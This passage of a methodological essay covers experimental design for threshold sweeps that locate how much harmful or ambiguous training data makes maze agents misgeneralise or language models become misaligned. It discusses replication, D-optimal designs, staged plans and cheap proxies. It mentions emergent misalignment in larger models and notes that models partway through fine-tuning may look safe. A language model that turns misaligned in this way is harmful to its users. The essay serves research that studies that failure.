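Replicates are useful because the model may be wrong. Suppose the researcher keeps the raw scores, and single runs at four neighbouring values of x give failure rates of 5, 90, 10 and 95%. Seeds may be splitting into two groups, or the outcome may alternate as x changes. Running four seeds at a single value can settle the question, because if their scores also split, x can't be the reason. Replicates can also reveal a ceiling on the share of runs that fail. If that share never exceeds 70%, however few distinguishing levels there are, eight runs at the failing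 end have only a 6% chance of all failing. One run at each of eight values near the threshold would give almost no information about the ceiling.

Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Replication or exploration?*, worked out when a Gaussian process search should repeat an old configuration. Their search picks each run to minimize the surrogate's uncertainty, averaged over the whole search space. They prove that repeating is best if the noise at every untested configuration exceeds a level that depends on the kernel and the runs so far. In one example, two noise patterns are identical at all five tested configurations but differ in between, and the best sixth run is a repeat under one pattern and a new configuration under the other.

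Choosing only the best next run can overlook the value of a new configuration as a place for later replicates. Binois and colleagues instead compare sequences of several runs, each with one new configuration and replicates before or after it, and carry out only the first run of the best sequence. In one example, the best sequence of four runs repeated three old configurations before trying a new one.

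These results apply only partly to a threshold search, which doesn't need an accurate surrogate everywhere. They suggest replicating where noise is high, and for pass-or-fail runs the noise is highest at the threshold. Lyu and Ludkovski (2020), in *Adaptive Batching for Gaussian Process Surrogates*, studied level-set searches directly and found that replication becomes more useful as the search concentrates its runs in one area. But the benefit they report is mainly faster computation with little loss of accuracy. Fitting a surrogate to thousands of quick simulations is slow, and replicates speed it up because the software can work with averages. With 48 training runs, fitting takes seconds even without replicates.

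In the 48-run problem, the researcher can check the model by dividing the 32 later runs into eight seeds at each of four values, where the coarse fit predicts failure rates of 20, 40, 60 and 80%. If the coarse fit is about right, the standard error is 0.075, hardly worse than with all 32 runs at the estimate. Each value then has its own failure rate to compare with the fitted curve. With eight seeds, that rate is typically off by about 15 percentage points, so the comparison can expose a badly wrong model but not a slightly wrong one.

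### Optimal designs and what they assume

Runs at the threshold give no information about s, because the failure rate there is 50% however steep the curve is. A researcher who wants to estimate both θ and s needs runs on both sides of the threshold. The usual criterion for placing them is *D-optimality*, which minimizes the joint uncertainty about the two parameters.

For the logistic curve the answer is easy to derive. Put half the runs at θ − zs and half at θ + zs. The information about θ is then proportional to p(1 − p), and the information about s to p(1 − p)z². D-optimality maximizes the product of the two, which means maximizing p(1 − p)z. A larger z gives the runs more leverage on the slope but makes their outcomes more predictable. The best compromise satisfies

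z·tanh(z/2) = 1

which gives z = 1.54 and failure rates of 17.6% and 82.4%. Atkinson and Woods confirm that no design with more points does better.

On the gradual curve, this means 24 runs at distinguishing levels of about 0.25% and 24 at about 1%. The standard error of the threshold is 0.076, compared with 0.058 if every run were at the threshold. The estimate of s is 0.20, with a standard error of 0.05. The even grid gives larger standard errors, 0.13 for the threshold and 0.07 for s.

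But the researcher has to know θ and s to find the two points. Atkinson and Woods calculated how much efficiency a design loses when the researcher assumes the wrong slope. A design with 50% efficiency needs twice as many runs as the best design to reach the same precision.

| Guess about the slope | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Correct | 100% |
| Curve twice as gradual as it really is | 58% |
| Curve four times as gradual | 5.7% |
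| Curve twice as steep as it really is | 75% |
| Curve four times as steep | 42% |

It is much safer to guess too steep than too gradual. Suppose the researcher plans for s = 0.2 and the true value is 0.05. The failure rates at the two chosen points are then 99.8% and 0.2%. Nine times out of ten, all 24 runs at one point will fail and all 24 at the other will pass. These 48 runs only narrow the threshold to a range a factor of four wide, which two runs would have done.

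Atkinson and Woods note that a two-point design also can't show whether the logistic model fits, because some logistic curve passes exactly through any two failure rates. They recommend guessing the parameters, carrying out a few runs of the design that is optimal for that guess, re-estimating, and repeating. Their rule of thumb for an informative experiment is to keep failure rates between about 15% and 85%.

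Someone who can't work in steps can spread the runs more widely. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider (2026), in *Simple, robust and near optimal designs*, compared designs for toxicology experiments with a continuous response. They averaged each design's efficiency over guesses that were wrong by a factor of up to 20 for the midpoint of the curve and up to 4.5 for its slope. The optimal design for the original guess averaged 47% efficiency. A design with eight doses, each 2.7 times the last, plus large groups at zero and at the highest possible dose, averaged 73%, and still had 87% when the guess was right.

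With 48 runs, that design would put nine or ten at each end and three or four at each of the eight values between. The ends get more runs because the model also estimates a floor and a ceiling. That is probably too many end runs for a maze agent that either learns the goal or doesn't, but it seems about right for a language model whose share of bad answers may level off anywhere. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider advise a pilot experiment when the uncertainty is greater than they assumed, and warn that their designs fail if the response rises and then falls.

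An adaptive search such as a staircase may cover too narrow a range of probabilities to estimate both the slope and the threshold, according to *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition*. In the paper's simulations, as few as three fixed levels were enough. But its method pools data from many people, so three levels might not be enough for a single sweep.

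A pilot stage doesn't guarantee a better result, either. In a toxicology case study, *Failure of Optimal Design Theory?* (2025) describes two-stage designs as generally better than one-stage designs, but in its example the two-stage design scored worse (8.413 versus 8.332, where lower is better). A pilot uses up runs, so it is worthwhile only if the initial guess was poor, as it usually will be in threshold sweeps on new tasks.

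### A staged plan

Engineers who test explosives and other devices that work only once have used staged plans for decades. *Gonogo* (Roediger, 2020) documents software that divides such a test into three phases. The first continues until some item has fired at a lower level than one that didn't. The second uses D-optimal points, and the third concentrates on the failure rate that matters to the user. In one simulated test, the phases took 10, 6 and 15 trials, and the last targeted the 90% level. A developer who can tolerate 10% failures might likewise use half the runs to locate that level rather than the 50% crossing.

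For the 48-run problem, a reasonable division is:

1. Train 16 runs on an even logarithmic grid over the whole range, one seed each.
2. Use 6 runs to check for several crossings. Repeat any out-of-order value with three new seeds. If every value is in order, repeat the two values next to the change.
3. Use 14 runs to refine the estimate. If outcomes are mixed, fit a curve and train several seeds at values with predicted failure rates between 15% and 85%. If they separate cleanly, search inside the bracket in two batches of seven.
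4. Train 6 fresh seeds at each end of the final bracket.

If a value fails again with all three new seeds in the second stage while its neighbours on both sides pass, it marks a second failing region. The researcher should then refine each crossing separately, with fewer runs for each. The coarse grid has gaps of 0.27, so it can still miss a region narrower than about a factor of two.

The refinement should extend half a gap beyond the bracket on each side, because the coarse runs can put the bracket in the wrong place even when the curve is sharp. One of the 16 values, 0.46%, is just below the threshold, and on the sharp curve a run there has a one-in-six chance of passing. If it passes, the bracket appears to be 0.25% to 0.46%, which excludes the true threshold. Nearly every run in a search confined to that bracket would fail, and the researcher would have to work out why.

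How narrow the final bracket can be depends on the curve, because the fresh seeds confirm it only if all six fail at the lower end and all six pass at the upper end. On the sharp curve, a bracket from 0.40% to 0.63% would be confirmed 92% of the time. On the gradual curve, the failure rates at those ends are 62% and 38%, so the bracket would almost certainly not be confirmed. Even a bracket from 0.13% to 1.9%, a factor of 15 wide, would be confirmed only about half the time. For the gradual curve, it is better to report the fitted threshold with its interval and use the last twelve runs mainly to check that the curve reaches high and low failure rates. The plan's standard error on this curve is about 0.09, compared with 0.07 for the two-stage design, because some of the runs go to the checks.

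Reporting the clean end of the bracket as the threshold would be a mistake. United Nations tests for explosives report a similar value, called the "limiting stimulus". The tester lowers the impact or friction until a set number of trials in a row (3, 6 or 25, depending on the test) produce no explosion. Christensen and Novik (2026), in *Stop using limiting stimuli as a measure of sensitivities of energetic materials*, point out that this value is partly a property of the procedure. They simulated one material 100,000 times under two interpretations of the same friction test, one with the standard loads and one with every intermediate load, and the spread of results was very different. The method also provides no confidence interval, whereas a 50% point has one and doesn't change with the step size.

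The figure depends on the number of seeds, as does the first detectable departure from baseline. On the gradual curve, three runs have a 50% chance of all passing when the share of distinguishing levels is 0.9%. For 25 runs to have the same chance, the share must be 2.6%.

### Cheaper proxies

Researchers can stretch a budget by doing some of the work with shorter runs or smaller models. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a standard run of 200 million steps with the cheese took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor. A sweep of 48 such runs would take 32 hours, or about 240 hours if each run lasted 1.5 billion steps.

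The short runs would give a different threshold, though, because longer training let agents in Cheese on a Dish succeed with a smaller share of distinguishing levels. A sweep of short runs could therefore put the threshold up to ten times too high for an agent trained longer. That error is safe, since the developer would only collect more distinguishing levels than necessary. But short runs are likely to make harmful data look safer than it is, because a language model partway through fine-tuning may still behave well at a share of bad examples that would misalign it by the end.

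Stopping unpromising runs early has a similar problem. Franceschi and colleagues describe *racing*, a tuning method that trains many configurations in parallel and replaces each one once there is enough evidence against it. In tuning, a configuration that does badly early is probably not the best. But a researcher running a threshold sweep needs to know whether each run eventually fails, and the runs near the threshold are the most likely to change late. It makes sense to stop a run early only when earlier runs at similar values have shown that its outcome won't change.

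The position of the threshold and the shape of the curve can both differ between small and large models. There seems to be little direct research on how well thresholds carry over from small models to large ones, and the indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in their largest models, so a sweep with smaller ones might have found no threshold. In the question-forming task of Zhao and colleagues, three-layer models all behaved alike at a mixture where six-layer models split into two groups. Someone who took the slope from the small models could easily plan for too gradual a curve, which is the more damaging mistake.

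We can roughly estimate how many small runs are worthwhile. Suppose that a small run takes a twentieth of the compute of a full-size one, that both curves have s = 0.2, and that the two thresholds typically differ by 0.5 units, a factor of three. An even grid of 160 small runs locates the small model's threshold to within 0.07. The large model's threshold is then uncertain by √(0.07² + 0.5²), or about 0.5, and more small runs can't reduce it below 0.5. A grid of 20 small runs locates the small model's threshold to within 0.2, which leaves the large model's threshold uncertain by 0.54.

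So 20 small runs are nearly as useful as 160, and together they take only as much compute as one full-size run. They shorten the range for the coarse sweep from 4 units to about 2, which saves roughly eight full-size runs. Before relying on the shorter range, the researcher should train a few full-size models at each end. If the models at both ends fail, or both pass, the shorter range is in the wrong place and the coarse sweep has to cover the whole range.
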